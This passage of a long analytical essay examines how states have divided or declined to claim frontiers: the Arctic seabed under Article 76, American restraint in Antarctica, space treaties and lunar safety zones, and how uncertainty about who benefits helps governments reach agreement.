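This gives each state a reason to file for as much as the geology allows. Suppose two countries sit at opposite ends of a ridge 1,500 kilometres long and expect to split any overlap equally. If both file only as far as the midpoint, each gets 750 kilometres. If one files for the whole ridge and the other stops at the midpoint, they split the 750-kilometre overlap and end up with 1,125 and 375. If both file for the whole ridge, each gets 750 again. In March 2021 Russia extended its submission as far as Canada's 200-mile line, and in December 2022 Canada extended its own along the ridge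 to Russia's line. Although this looks like a race, a larger claim on paper keeps nobody out, and a state that responds a year later loses nothing.

The neighbours have also had to cooperate for the procedure to work. Under its rules, the commission examines a disputed area only if every party to the dispute consents. Denmark and Russia agreed in March 2014 not to block each other. Canada and the United States told the commission they did not object to it considering Russia's case, provided its recommendations did not affect their own rights. On the American side, Russia ended its claim at a boundary it agreed with the United States in 1990, although Russia's continental margin continues past that line. Russia has never ratified the agreement, but both governments still apply it.

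Filing first gave Russia one advantage. The commission gave revised submissions priority over the main queue, so Russia got its second answer while Denmark and Canada waited for their first. According to the United Nations' *Submissions to the CLCS*, neither of their Arctic submissions had a panel by November 2025. The commission had by then issued recommendations on 35 of 98 original submissions, only four of them since the start of 2023. At that pace the rest would take more than forty years. The commission's approval does not give Russia legal priority over the ridge, but Russia could negotiate from a stronger position if the commission has not yet examined the others' submissions.

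### American limits without the commission

In December 2023 the United States announced the outer limits of its extended continental shelf, which covers about a million square kilometres, roughly half of it in the Arctic. Because it is not a party to the convention, it had not gone through the commission, but it said that it had followed Article 76, which it regards as customary law. It can also argue that since a state has rights to its shelf without proclaiming them, it does not need anyone's approval to have them.

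Russia rejected the American limits in March 2024, although they do not overlap with its own Arctic submission (The Arctic Institute, 2024). It rejected them again at the ISA in July 2026 and said that any unilateral American development of resources within them would be unacceptable, according to Xinhua's *Russia rejects U.S. unilateral expansion of continental shelf boundaries* (2026). Rivalry probably explains part of this, but the complaint has some merit because the United States claims the wide shelf that UNCLOS gives coastal states without accepting the convention's duties. It is also considering permits to mine the Area, which lies beyond any state's shelf.

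Still, the American limits differ from a land grab because other governments can check them against a published formula. An American claim to the whole Arctic seabed would plainly fail that test. The United States has given up the chance to make its limits final and binding, so their security depends on whether other countries accept them. The American limits overlap with Canada's, and in 2024 the two governments set up a task force to negotiate a boundary.

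### Enclosure with a small payment

Critics can fairly say that Article 76 avoids a race by giving seabed to countries that already have long coastlines. Every extension of a national shelf shrinks the Area, the international seabed designated as the common heritage of mankind. If Russia's claim to the Gakkel Ridge succeeds, the ridge will no longer be part of the Area.

Negotiators linked the shelf's outer limits to a system of payments by coastal states, according to *Article 76 of the LOSC*, a legal study of how they drafted the rule. Under Article 82, a state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site beyond 200 nautical miles, then 1 per cent of the output in the sixth year. The rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7 per cent, where it stays. The ISA distributes the money among the convention's members, with particular regard to the poorest and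 to landlocked countries. Harakalova (2024) sees these payments as offsetting the wider shelf.

These payments offset little of the coastal state's gain. A field that produces $1 billion of oil a year for twenty years would yield $840 million for other countries, or 4.2 per cent of the oil's value. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral it extracts pays nothing, and the United States owes nothing because it has not joined the convention. The payments may be useful to a small landlocked state, but they do not make the extended shelf a shared resource.

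No one represents the rest of the world while the commission decides. The commission publishes only a summary of its reasoning because much of the data is confidential. A Russian member advised Russia on its submission, although he did not sit on the panel that examined it. Denmark and Canada had little reason to object to a generous reading of Russia's claim along the Lomonosov Ridge, since they want their own claims at the other end read the same way. This resembles the situation after Berlin, when a claimant needed to satisfy only the other claimants. But here the commission's scientists have a fixed text to apply, and they have sometimes refused claims, as they did with Russia's on the Gakkel Ridge.

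### Clear coasts and modest stakes

A rule that gives seabed to the state with the nearest coast works only if states agree on who owns the coast. In the Arctic they mostly do. In the South China Sea, several governments claim the same islands. Malaysia and Vietnam made a joint submission there in May 2009, China objected, and by November 2025 the commission still had not appointed a panel. Britain's submission for the seabed around the Falkland Islands, which Argentina also claims, has waited just as long. Antarctica has no agreed owners, so there is no agreed coast to measure from. The Moon has no coast, so states would first have to agree on another basis for giving one country a better right than another before they could use this kind of rule in space.

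Even in the Arctic, ownership of a coast could be disputed. President Trump has repeatedly said that the United States should own Greenland. Denmark's case for the ridge depends entirely on Greenland, so whoever governed the island would take over that claim.

The Arctic may also have stayed calm because the disputed seabed is not worth fighting over. Reuters reported in 2008 that the region might hold up to a quarter of the world's undiscovered oil and gas. But US Geological Survey scientists concluded in 2009 that most of it was probably under less than 500 metres of water, and much of that shallow seabed is within 200 nautical miles of a coast, where ownership is usually clear. The Lomonosov Ridge is remote, deep and under ice for much of the year. No company is waiting to drill there, so the three governments can wait decades for an answer.

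The North Sea is a better test of whether allocation by coastline lasts once something valuable is found. Britain and Norway agreed in 1965 to divide their shelf along a line midway between their coasts, and four years later drillers found the first of the giant oil fields on the Norwegian side. When the Frigg gas field was found to cross the line, the two governments agreed to develop it as a single unit and share the gas. Britain and Norway were close allies, whereas Russia is not allied with Denmark or Canada, but Britain did not reopen the agreement even when moving the line would have been worth a great deal of money.

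## Why leading powers claimed neither Antarctica nor the Moon, and what space law leaves open

Britain and Norway kept to a line they had drawn before anyone found oil. The United States and the Soviet Union, the two strongest powers of the Cold War, claimed no part of Antarctica or the Moon, although both were active there. According to *Bungled publicity*, a history of American policy in Antarctica, American expeditions had explored more of the continent than those of all seven claimant countries combined. Only the United States has landed people on the Moon. The Soviet Union had bases in Antarctica and landed probes on the Moon.

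### The American refusal to recognise claims

In 1924 an American citizen asked the State Department whether the United States owned the part of Antarctica that a naval expedition had explored in 1840. The secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, replied that discovering unknown land and formally taking possession of it gave no valid claim without "an actual settlement". A month earlier he had told Norway much the same about any land the explorer Roald Amundsen might find in the Arctic. Nobody could settle on polar ice at the time, so Hughes's test ruled out every claim there, including any American one. Muntean (2025), in *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*, regards the test as the foundation of American policy ever since.

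The test was stricter than the ones arbitrators soon used. Within seven years, Huber had awarded Palmas based on slight evidence of government, and the king of Italy had awarded Clipperton based on a single visit.

The United States at first applied the test to its own explorers. The naval officer Richard Byrd flew to the South Pole in 1929 on an expedition that Washington described to New Zealand as purely scientific, and President Hoover congratulated him without claiming any territory. In 1934 Britain complained that Byrd's next expedition was running a post office and a radio station in New Zealand's sector without permission. The State Department left these complaints unanswered but, for the first time, reserved whatever rights the United States or its citizens might have.

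By reserving its rights, the United States could collect grounds for a claim without making one. In 1936 Congress approved a gold medal for the explorer Lincoln Ellsworth for claiming about 350,000 square miles on the country's behalf, but the government never adopted his claim. Two years later the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, advised Ellsworth to claim whatever he discovered, even inside other countries' sectors, but refused to put the advice in writing. In July 1939 the United Press Association's *To Forestall Germany* reported that President Roosevelt was sending Byrd back to confirm American claims before Germany could act. Officials then disagreed for a decade about whether Antarctica mattered to national security (*Tethered to an iceberg*, 2009). Even the 1948 American proposal for joint rule would have begun with an American claim (Reynolds, *History of United States Policy in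 Antarctica*, 1963).

That proposal left out the Soviet Union, which learned of the talks from public statements and the press. In *The Soviet Memorandum on the Antarctic, 1950* (1950), the Soviet Government recalled that the Russian navigators Bellingshausen and Lazarev had sailed around the continent in the early nineteenth century, and that Soviet whaling fleets worked in its waters. The government refused to recognise any settlement that excluded the Soviet Union, but did not claim any land.

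### How close the United States came to a claim

By 1957 the American government had privately decided to give up its restraint. In May Boggs circulated a draft policy stating that the question was "not whether to assert a claim but when". In June the National Security Council (1957) approved a plan to announce the full American claim after the International Geophysical Year, subject to one more review. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, opened the discussion by saying that the country already had a good enough basis for its claims and need not spend more on science there. The defence secretary still complained about the expense, and the budget director thought it a very bad time to stake out claims. Dulles's view was hardly consistent with that of Hughes, who had held that exploration alone gave no title. Muntean notes that the United States never disavowed the 1924 policy, though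 the plan approved in June would have reversed it.

The US Navy wanted the United States to claim territory in Antarctica early. It was spending heavily at McMurdo Sound, which New Zealand claimed, so in January 1958 Admiral Arleigh Burke worried that the United States might be "building a house on someone else's lot". The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records another official warning that if the Soviet Union announced a claim first, Washington would not know which areas to claim in response.

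In February the intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would ignore an American claim in Antarctica and probably not make one of its own. According to the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958), the Soviet Union had five bases there and meant to stay. Claiming one area would start a quarrel and imply a limit on where Soviet expeditions could work, while reserving all its rights left it free to go anywhere. Moscow would probably attend a conference if Washington called one without making a claim, but would probably stay away if Washington made a claim first.

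When the National Security Council (1958) returned to the question on 6 March, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to claim territory as soon as possible and give the Soviet Union no say in running the continent. Dulles admitted that he had started with the same view, but he now thought that a wide American claim would immediately bring conflicting ones, and that only force could remove the Soviets. Above all, he wanted to keep military bases out of Antarctica. The council chose to negotiate. The acting defence secretary suggested still having claims ready to proclaim, and nobody seems to have objected.

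Two months later Washington invited the Soviet Union and ten other countries to a conference. In June the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a Melbourne newspaper that all interested countries should decide who had jurisdiction in areas such as Antarctica, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Khrushchev on Antarctica*. The US Senate approved the resulting treaty in 1960 by 66 votes to 21. Its opponents distrusted the Soviet Union and resented that the United States had not claimed a share of the continent.

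### From satellites to the Moon

The council had also discussed space at its meeting of 6 March 1958. A scientific adviser told it that developing a rocket able to carry a man to the Moon would cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

Before the first satellites, many governments leaned towards the idea that a state's airspace might extend into space. The Soviet Union favoured this idea for security reasons, having rejected an American proposal that each country let the other photograph it from the air. But in October 1957 its satellite Sputnik passed over other countries, which made it hard for Moscow to object when American satellites did the same. Freeman's *The impact of US-China strategic competition on the idea of space* describes how Moscow had accepted by the early 1960s that space should be open to everyone, like the high seas. Some equatorial countries later claimed the orbits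 above them, with little success.

In December 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously declared that no state could appropriate outer space or any celestial body. The declaration was not binding, so in 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a treaty. Their drafts were similar and took much of their content from earlier UN resolutions and the Antarctic Treaty. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft also covered the space between them, as does the final Outer Space Treaty, which governments began signing in January 1967.

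Delegates argued more about sharing the benefits of space than about sovereignty. The United Arab Republic, as Egypt then called itself, opposed moving the promise of benefits for all countries to the preamble, where it might have become purely theoretical. A French delegate asked whether "use" of the Moon could include extracting minerals, which the treaty left unresolved. He found such extraction hard to imagine at the time, according to Bird, but wanted states to know what they were agreeing to.

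Apollo 11's crew planted an American flag on the Moon in July 1969. That November, Congress required later American missions to do the same. The law describes the flag as "a symbolic gesture of national pride" and not a declaration of national appropriation. Norway, by contrast, claimed territory in Greenland in 1931 by endorsing a flag that private hunters had raised there.

### Why neither power made a claim

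Low economic value is a weak explanation for why the leading powers didn't claim Antarctica. In 1957 American officials thought the continent had little or no economic value, but they still planned to claim part of it because an announcement would cost almost nothing. Low value mattered mainly because it made the claim easy to give up when a treaty offered something better. It explains more about the Moon, where nobody expected to earn money for decades. Even so, the US Army had studied plans for a lunar outpost in 1959, so occupying the Moon was at least conceivable.

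In Africa, fear of a rival's claim had driven governments to claim land they barely wanted. Antarctica was different because a claim there would not have kept the rival out. In the two-state game, a lone claimant gets the whole frontier because the other state stays away. If the other state instead ignores the claim and keeps using half the frontier, the claimant gets 5 minus the cost of 3, which leaves 2. A state that makes no claim gets 5 whether or not its rival makes one, so neither has a reason to claim.

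The Soviet Union had already behaved this way when it built its bases on land that Australia claimed. Dulles was probably too sure that an American claim would set off a Soviet one, which the CIA thought unlikely. But the CIA's forecast was also a good argument for restraint, because by making a claim the United States would probably have lost the conference, and with it the chance to ban military bases. This is the best-documented reason for the American decision.

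Alliance politics can explain at most part of the US restraint in Antarctica. According to the draft that Boggs circulated, Britain, Australia and New Zealand wanted the United States to claim the large unclaimed sector and would not have minded wider claims. Argentina and Chile were much more sensitive about their territory. A wish not to offend allies may explain why the United States did not claim land in their sectors, but not why it left the unclaimed sector alone. No ally had a claim on the Moon, so this concern did not apply there.

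Both superpowers wanted their satellites to pass over other countries freely, which probably explains why they rejected sovereignty in orbit. It explains less about why they did not claim the Moon, since a government could leave every orbit open and still claim land there. The American draft treaty of 1966 did not cover empty space, which suggests that Washington already considered its satellites safe.

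The option to claim territory later was important in Antarctica. The CIA believed Moscow wanted to keep that option, the acting defence secretary recommended that Washington keep it too, and the Antarctic Treaty protects whatever grounds for a claim each had in 1959. The Outer Space Treaty contains no such protection. For the Moon, it seems more likely that each superpower gave up a claim it could not yet use so that the other would do the same. Bird mentions another theory, that they wanted to settle the rules before newly independent countries could propose different ones. That might explain why the talks moved unusually fast, but the superpowers could have had both motives.

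### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves open

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", requires that they benefit every country, and gives all states free access to every part of the Moon. Bird argues that the negotiators understood these benefits as knowledge, not money. Article II forbids national appropriation by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". So a state cannot gain title even by keeping people there permanently, let alone by a brief visit like France's to Clipperton.

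Article II bars "national" appropriation, and some people have concluded that private owners may take what states cannot. The American Gregory Nemitz claimed the asteroid Eros and billed NASA $20 for parking after one of its probes landed there in 2001. A federal court dismissed his case. Private ownership of land depends on a government to recognise and enforce it, and a government that did so on the Moon would be treating lunar land as subject to its own law. Article VI also makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space, which they must authorise and supervise, though some governments may do this badly. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) complain in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that the United States is giving way to commercial operators' demands.

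The treaty sets no limit on how long a state may use a site. A state keeps control of the equipment it lands, and other states must show "due regard" for its activities and consult it before doing anything that might cause harmful interference. A state that keeps a base in place for fifty years gains no title to the ground, but later arrivals have to work around the base. Barentine and Venkatesan expect the first arrivals to take the best sites in this way.

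Under Article XVI, any of the treaty's 118 parties can leave a year after giving written notice. A state could spend ten years building a mine under the treaty's protection and give notice once the mine worked, leaving its rivals twelve months to respond. Leaving might not free it to claim the site, because many lawyers regard the ban on claims as customary law, which would still bind the state. The remaining parties could also refuse to recognise its claim, but they could not easily remove its equipment.

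### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further by applying the common heritage principle to the Moon and its resources. Under Article 11, no state, company or person may own the surface or any resources "in place". Members also promise to set up an international regime to govern mining when it is about to become feasible. The regime would share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and those that contributed to exploring the Moon. These terms are vaguer than the original seabed rules and do not explicitly require members to share money.

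The vagueness did not persuade the space powers to join. A government that joined would have accepted a duty to share before it knew how much, and its companies would have had to find investors on those terms. The L5 Society, an American group that promoted space settlement, campaigned against the agreement, and the United States never signed it. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, never signed it either. Rabitz describes a more general obstacle: whoever mines a scarce resource first will lose from any scheme that redistributes it, unless the scheme offers something in return.

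The Moon Agreement has only 17 parties, none of them a major space power. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, about eighteen months after joining the rival Artemis Accords. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind* nevertheless predicts that developing countries will demand a share if space mining begins, as they did for the seabed.

### National laws and the Artemis Accords

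The American law of 2015 entitles citizens to any space resource they have "obtained", so it gives them no right to ice still in the ground. Luxembourg passed a law in 2017 that lets companies own space resources, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed in 2019 and 2021. Luxembourg hoped to attract foreign firms, but the first generation of asteroid-mining start-ups failed, as Rabitz notes.

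Each of these laws guarantees ownership only in the courts of the country that passed it. The laws still make a mine more valuable, because the operator can sell what it extracts with less risk in any country that has one. The reciprocating states tried to protect seabed licences in the same way in the 1980s. The difference is that no equivalent of UNCLOS obliges most other countries to reject title to lunar ice.

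In April 2020 President Trump ordered officials to seek international support for this approach, and declared in the same order that the United States does not view space as a "global commons". The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles, followed in October. Their signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also promise to share scientific data, but make no such promise about profits. By July 2025, 56 countries had signed.

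### Whether a miner can own what it digs up

Supporters of ownership point out that Article II covers the Moon but does not mention material removed from it, and that Article I allows states to use the Moon. They compare mined ice to fish caught on the high seas. Practice so far also favours ownership. Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil and Soviet probes about 0.3 kilograms, and each government treated its samples as its property. In 1993 Sotheby's auctioned a few grains of the Soviet material to a private buyer. The Moon Agreement's separate rule about resources "in place" would also have been less necessary if the Outer Space Treaty had already covered them.

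Russia disagrees. It told the UN that everything in space belongs to all in common, even after extraction, so nobody can own it. In its view, a state that grants such ownership is extending its power beyond its own territory. Critics can add that taking a few kilograms for laboratories is a poor precedent for a mine that uses up a whole deposit. If a company mined an asteroid 20 metres across until nothing was left, no one else could ever use it. The company would never have claimed the asteroid, but it would arguably have used it as fully as an owner could.

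Based on the treaty's text, supporters have the better case for material that a miner has already dug up. A ban on taking minerals would have been a major restriction, and the negotiators did not write one even after a delegate raised the question. Critics are more convincing about small asteroids and exclusive sites, where taking the material can mean taking the whole place.

China's position is closer to the American one than its rhetoric suggests. It is planning a lunar research station with Russia, and its state media quoted an expert who compared the Artemis Accords to European colonial "enclosure". Since 2024 Chinese diplomats have called space a global commons, a term China once rejected as a tool of American dominance. But Bird found that when China told a UN working group what countries should share, it listed only data and research and did not mention the Moon Agreement. Russia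 praised that agreement but has never joined it. Belgium warned that the "club based model" of the Accords could raise tensions. Australia belongs to both the Accords and the Moon Agreement and sees no conflict between them.

The working group has until 2027 to recommend principles for space resources. Its parent committee would have to approve them by consensus, which gives both the United States and Russia a veto, and the General Assembly could then adopt them in a non-binding resolution. As of late 2026, governments still disagree about whether a miner owns lunar ice.

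### One operator on the best ice

The Artemis Accords also provide for safety zones. An operator announces an area in which other activities could harmfully interfere with its own, and other signatories coordinate with it before they enter. Such zones are needed because the Moon has no air to slow the dust that a landing rocket throws up, and the dust can damage equipment far away. Under the Accords, a zone should be sized to suit the operation, end when the operation does and respect the right of free access. Freeman reports that sceptics nevertheless fear a land grab.

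Suppose the best ice on the Moon lies in a circular deposit of 10 square kilometres. An operator builds a plant in the middle and digs up a tenth of a square kilometre a year. The radius of the plant's safety zone determines how much of the deposit is closed to others.

| Radius of the zone | Area of the zone | Share of the deposit inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 0.8 km² | 8% |
| 1 km | 3.1 km² | 31% |
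| 2 km | 12.6 km² | 100% |

A zone with a radius of 2 kilometres gives the operator sole access to the whole deposit. The zone is temporary, but at this rate of extraction the ice will last a hundred years.

Such a position could be very profitable. Suppose the operator can produce water for $1 million a tonne, while a rival on poorer ice needs $3 million. If the operator sells 1,000 tonnes a year at just under the rival's cost, its annual profit is almost $2 billion. Some of that may be a fair reward for finding the ice and taking the risk of going first, but much of it comes from keeping others off the deposit.

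A latecomer could not respond as the Soviet Union did in Antarctica, by ignoring the claim and building nearby. Antarctica has room for everyone's stations, but two mines on a few square kilometres of ice would interfere with each other. The latecomer could land inside the zone and insist on free access, but its government would have to pay for any damage that was its fault. The latecomer could also ask for consultations, but the operator could drag them out for years. It would have a good case that the zone is appropriation "by means of use", but no court could hear that case unless both governments agreed.

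The size of the zone therefore matters more than who owns the water. With a radius of half a kilometre, several operators could work the same deposit, each owning what it dug up, and competition would push the price down towards $1 million. The first operator could fairly object that rivals would profit from its exploration without paying for it, and that fewer companies would look for ice. A compromise would protect only the ground the first operator is working, plus a margin for dust, and let it charge newcomers for its survey data.

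Other countries might also want a share of the $2 billion. Suppose the operator sees a 30 per cent chance that rivals will challenge its zone and cost it half its profit. It then expects to keep $1.7 billion a year. If an international regime would protect its site in return for 10 per cent of the profit, the operator would keep $1.8 billion and should accept. At 20 per cent, it would keep only $1.6 billion and should refuse. If no rival could challenge its zone, the operator would have no financial reason to share.

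## Uncertainty over who will benefit as a condition for agreement

Governments may be more willing to accept rules for a frontier while they cannot tell who will gain from them. A company that already controls the best ice on the Moon has little financial reason to share it. But its government might have promised to share the ice before anyone found it, when a rival seemed just as likely to find it first.

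Writing about constitutions, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan described a veil of uncertainty, under which parties agree on rules because none can tell which rules will favour it. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to agreements between states. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he attributes the veil to anything that makes it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect a party's interests over time.

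### The argument in steps

1. A government judges a proposed rule by how it expects the rule to affect its own interests.
2. If it can tell which rule favours it, it holds out for that rule, and governments that would lose by the rule resist.
3. The more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for a government to tell whether it will gain or lose.
4. A government that cannot tell prefers a rule it could accept in any position, and above all one that protects it from disaster.
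5. If other governments are equally unsure, they prefer similar rules for the same reason, so they can agree.

The North Sea agreement of 1965 fits these steps well. Britain and Norway could tell where the line between them would run but not where the oil was. If they had known of a large field near the line, each would probably have argued for a line that put the field on its own side.

Step 4 assumes that governments are cautious, but one that liked to gamble might prefer a winner-take-all rule. Step 5 may also be too strong. *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a 2023 review on the economics website Econlib, accepts that uncertainty widens the scope for agreement on rules but leaves open whether it is enough to make everyone agree.

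Young, in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), proposed a model of such talks called institutional bargaining. As Levy, Young and Zürn describe it in *The Study of International Regimes* (1995), the parties seek a consensus without knowing exactly what payoffs are possible, so they have a reason to look for arrangements that benefit everyone as well as to argue over shares. But Levy and colleagues also warn against searching for conditions that every agreement must meet, because some states strike deals with a clear idea of what each will get. The five Arctic states did so in 2008, when they endorsed rules they knew would give them most of the seabed.

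### Real and imagined ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls, in his better-known veil of ignorance, asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. People do know it, so the exercise is a way of thinking about justice and does not predict what they will accept. Buchanan relied on uncertainty that people really have. According to Econlib, his standard example was liability for accidents. Two drivers may argue bitterly after a crash. Before it happens, neither knows who will cause it or who will be hurt, so they can more easily agree on a rule.

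This difference affects how fair the result is. Liberty Fund (2013), an American educational foundation, explains that for both thinkers, rules have authority because people chose them under fair conditions. Rawls makes the conditions fair by taking away the knowledge that people would need to rig the rules. Under real uncertainty, people keep much more of that knowledge. When talks on the seabed or the Moon begin, everyone already knows which countries are landlocked and which have no rockets.

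Real uncertainty can also end, sometimes for only one side. A government that has secretly surveyed a frontier may support a seemingly fair division of it because it knows what lies on its side of the line. Rivals who suspect this have a reason to refuse even a fair proposal.

### What governments may be unsure about

Three kinds of uncertainty affect talks about a frontier:

- Uncertainty about value means that nobody knows what the frontier is worth.
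- Uncertainty about the winner means that nobody knows who would take it in a race.
- Uncertainty about the rules means that a government does not know which rule would give it the most.

Uncertainty about what a territory is worth and uncertainty about one's own share of it can occur separately. A landlocked country may not know what the seabed is worth or who would win a race for it, but still know that a rule based on coastlines would give it nothing. Two equally strong rivals may know what a frontier is worth but not which of them would get it.

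Uncertainty about value does not by itself make restraint more attractive. Suppose the frontier in the two-state game is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20, instead of certain to be worth 10. Its average value is still 10. If the rival holds back, claiming the frontier still brings 7 on average and holding back brings 5, so a state that cares only about averages still claims it.

Uncertainty about the winner or the rules does more to help states agree, because it can give a state that would otherwise be certain to lose a chance of winning. Rabitz points out that states agree much more easily when all of them gain something and argue only about how much than when some of them lose. A state that would refuse a rule if it knew it would lose 10 might accept the same rule if it were equally likely to lose 10 or gain 20.

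### A gamble for 10,000 units

Fin Moorhouse of Forethought shows how much uncertainty about the winner could matter. In his example, the United States and China expect AI to give one of them a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others if it chooses. Each has an even chance of winning 10,000 units of resources, and the loser gets 1. They can instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

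Moorhouse assumes that both powers have logarithmic utility, which means that they value each tenfold increase in resources equally. If 1 unit scores 0 and each tenfold increase adds 1, then 100 units score 2 and 10,000 score 4. An even gamble between 10,000 units and 1 unit has an average score of 2, so each power values it the same as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas the deal offers 5,000.

With the same scores, both countries prefer an even split if the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent. If that chance is *p*, the gamble gives the United States an average score of 4*p*, while the 5,000 units it would get from an even split score about 3.7. It therefore prefers the split if *p* is below about 92 per cent. China's chance is 1 − *p*, so it prefers the split if *p* is above about 8 per cent.

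Outside that range, they can still agree on unequal shares. The table shows the smallest guaranteed amount each side would accept and how much of the 10,000 units is left to bargain over.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's minimum | Other side's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

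Waiting usually shrinks the surplus. If the odds are even today and news next year will make one power a 90 per cent favourite, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever power the news favours. A power that is behind might hope to do better by waiting for its luck to change, but the two powers together still lose on average. With an 80 per cent favourite, the surplus is 8,409. If the favourite's chance is equally likely to move to 70 or 90 per cent, the surplus afterwards averages 7,685. Moorhouse proves that the expected surplus in this model never rises with time if both sides have the same information and revise the odds sensibly.

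### When the gain disappears

The result depends on how much the powers dislike risk. If they instead have linear utility, so that the ten-thousandth unit is worth as much to them as the first, an even gamble is worth 5,000.5 units to each. This exceeds the 5,000 each gets from the deal only because the winner's and loser's holdings add up to 10,001, while the deal divides 10,000. At any odds, the minimum amounts the two sides would accept also add up to 10,001, leaving no surplus for a deal to share. Square-root utility, under which a power needs four times the resources to be twice as satisfied, gives a result in between.

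| Utility | Value of an even gamble | Odds at which both prefer an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 | 8% to 92% |
| Square-root | 2,550 | 30% to 70% |
| Linear | 5,000.5 | None |

A government that mainly wants security and prosperity for its citizens should be wary of gambling for everything, because it can provide both with far less. A leader who wants to spread an ideology as widely as possible might value resources almost linearly, and one who wants supremacy could dislike an equal split because the rival gets half. Uncertainty about the outcome is therefore not enough to predict that two powers will agree.

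Powers with linear utility can still gain from a deal that avoids a wasteful race. If racing would reduce each power's payoff by 500 units, an even gamble is worth only 4,500.5 to each, and both prefer the split. Both prefer it only if each has between about a 45 and 55 per cent chance of winning, so uncertainty about the winner matters even to governments that do not mind risk.

The two sides must also roughly agree about the odds. If each believes it has a 95 per cent chance of winning, each demands 6,310 units, and no deal can give them both that much. Rivals in a race often have private reasons for confidence, so disagreement about the odds may be a more common obstacle than linear utility.

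The size of the prize relative to what each side already owns also matters. In Moorhouse's example, the deal is so attractive because the loser of a race would keep almost nothing. Suppose instead that two states with logarithmic utility each own 1,000 units and compete for a frontier worth 100. The winner would have 1,100 and the loser 1,000, so an even gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 1,048.8 or so. Splitting the frontier would give each 1,050, a gain of only about 1.2. A state that lost a race for Antarctica or lunar ice would likewise keep everything it owned at home. Fear of losing the prize can therefore explain little of the restraint in these cases, though fear of a damaging quarrel could explain more.

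### Antarctica, the seabed and Africa

Antarctic minerals are the best historical support for the argument. *Polar Prospects*, a 1989 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the minerals talks in its chapter *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*. The negotiators of 1959 left minerals out of the Antarctic Treaty because the matter was not urgent and they knew a broader agreement would be difficult. By 1969 companies had begun to ask treaty members about prospecting. In 1975 a Texas company applied unsuccessfully for an American permit to prospect in the Ross and Weddell Seas, and in 1977 the members urged everyone to hold back while they worked on rules.

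The study's opening chapter, *Summary, Issues, and Options*, explains that the members wanted rules before a major discovery because a country with a claim might afterward feel that it had too much to lose by compromising. A "gold rush" could then break up the whole treaty system. A 1988 New Zealand newspaper article, *Why a minerals treaty will help protect Antarctica*, likewise argued that governments were more likely to agree on strict environmental protection before mining than after it.

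Nobody made a major discovery, so these expectations remain untested. The members were also fairly sure how the rules would affect them. Argentina, for example, knew where its sector was and that it would gain from a rule that paid royalties to claimants. Nobody knew how much the minerals were worth. That uncertainty is hard to separate from low expectations, since the Office of Technology Assessment thought any mine or oil field was about three decades away, if it ever came. The talks may have gone more easily because governments expected little.

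In the seabed talks, negotiators expected nodules to earn large profits soon and thought they knew who would gain, which made agreement harder. Industrial countries and metal exporters could each estimate what a limit on production would cost or earn them, so they fought over it. Their expectations were wrong, but this did not help during the talks, because uncertainty makes governments flexible only if they are aware of it.

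In Africa, governments like Lord Rosebery's knew that they did not know what the interior contained, and this encouraged them to claim it.

The difference is whether a government could safely wait. Suppose a territory has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 40 and is otherwise worthless, and developing it costs 5. A state that had to develop the territory before learning its value would lose 1 on average, so it would stay away. But if the state can reserve the territory by planting a flag for 0.5, it can wait and pay the 5 only if the territory turns out to be valuable. Its average gain is then 3.5 (10 per cent of 35) minus 0.5 for the flag, or 3.

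That gain comes from the uncertainty. If everyone knew the territory was worth its average value of 4, nobody would pay 5 to develop it, and nobody would plant a flag to claim it.

Suppose there are two such states. If both plant flags and share the territory, each gains 1.25 on average. If they agree that flags do not count and that they will share whatever they find, each gains 1.75. Uncertainty about value therefore makes agreement easier when waiting is safe, but harder when a state can keep an option open by making a claim with little effort.

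In Africa, European powers kept such options open by signing cheap treaties with local rulers. In Antarctica, the treaty had already frozen territorial claims when the talks on minerals began, so countries could safely wait. Uncertainty about value may have eased those talks, but it does not explain the freeze, because American officials had planned a claim despite low expectations.

### Agreeing too early

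If governments know too little about who will benefit to fight over a treaty's terms, they may also know too little to choose good terms. Moorhouse distinguishes regret over a sensible bet that lost, such as insuring a house that never burns down, from regret over a decision that was already a mistake when it was made, because the person did not understand what the house was worth. His example of the second kind is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and unfamiliar with shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

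The seabed rules of 1982 mistakenly limited production in anticipation of a mining boom that never came. A simpler agreement to wait would have been safer in this respect, because a freeze lets governments choose later, when they know more. But a freeze can also be hard to end if every member has a veto.

Another remedy is to agree for a limited time. Moorhouse suggests a first deal that covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. He thinks the Antarctic Treaty may have been possible only because it allowed a review after 30 years, when members would know more about the continent's value. But one side may be much stronger by the time talks reopen and demand better terms. Both sides also have a reason to race for a stronger position as the date approaches.

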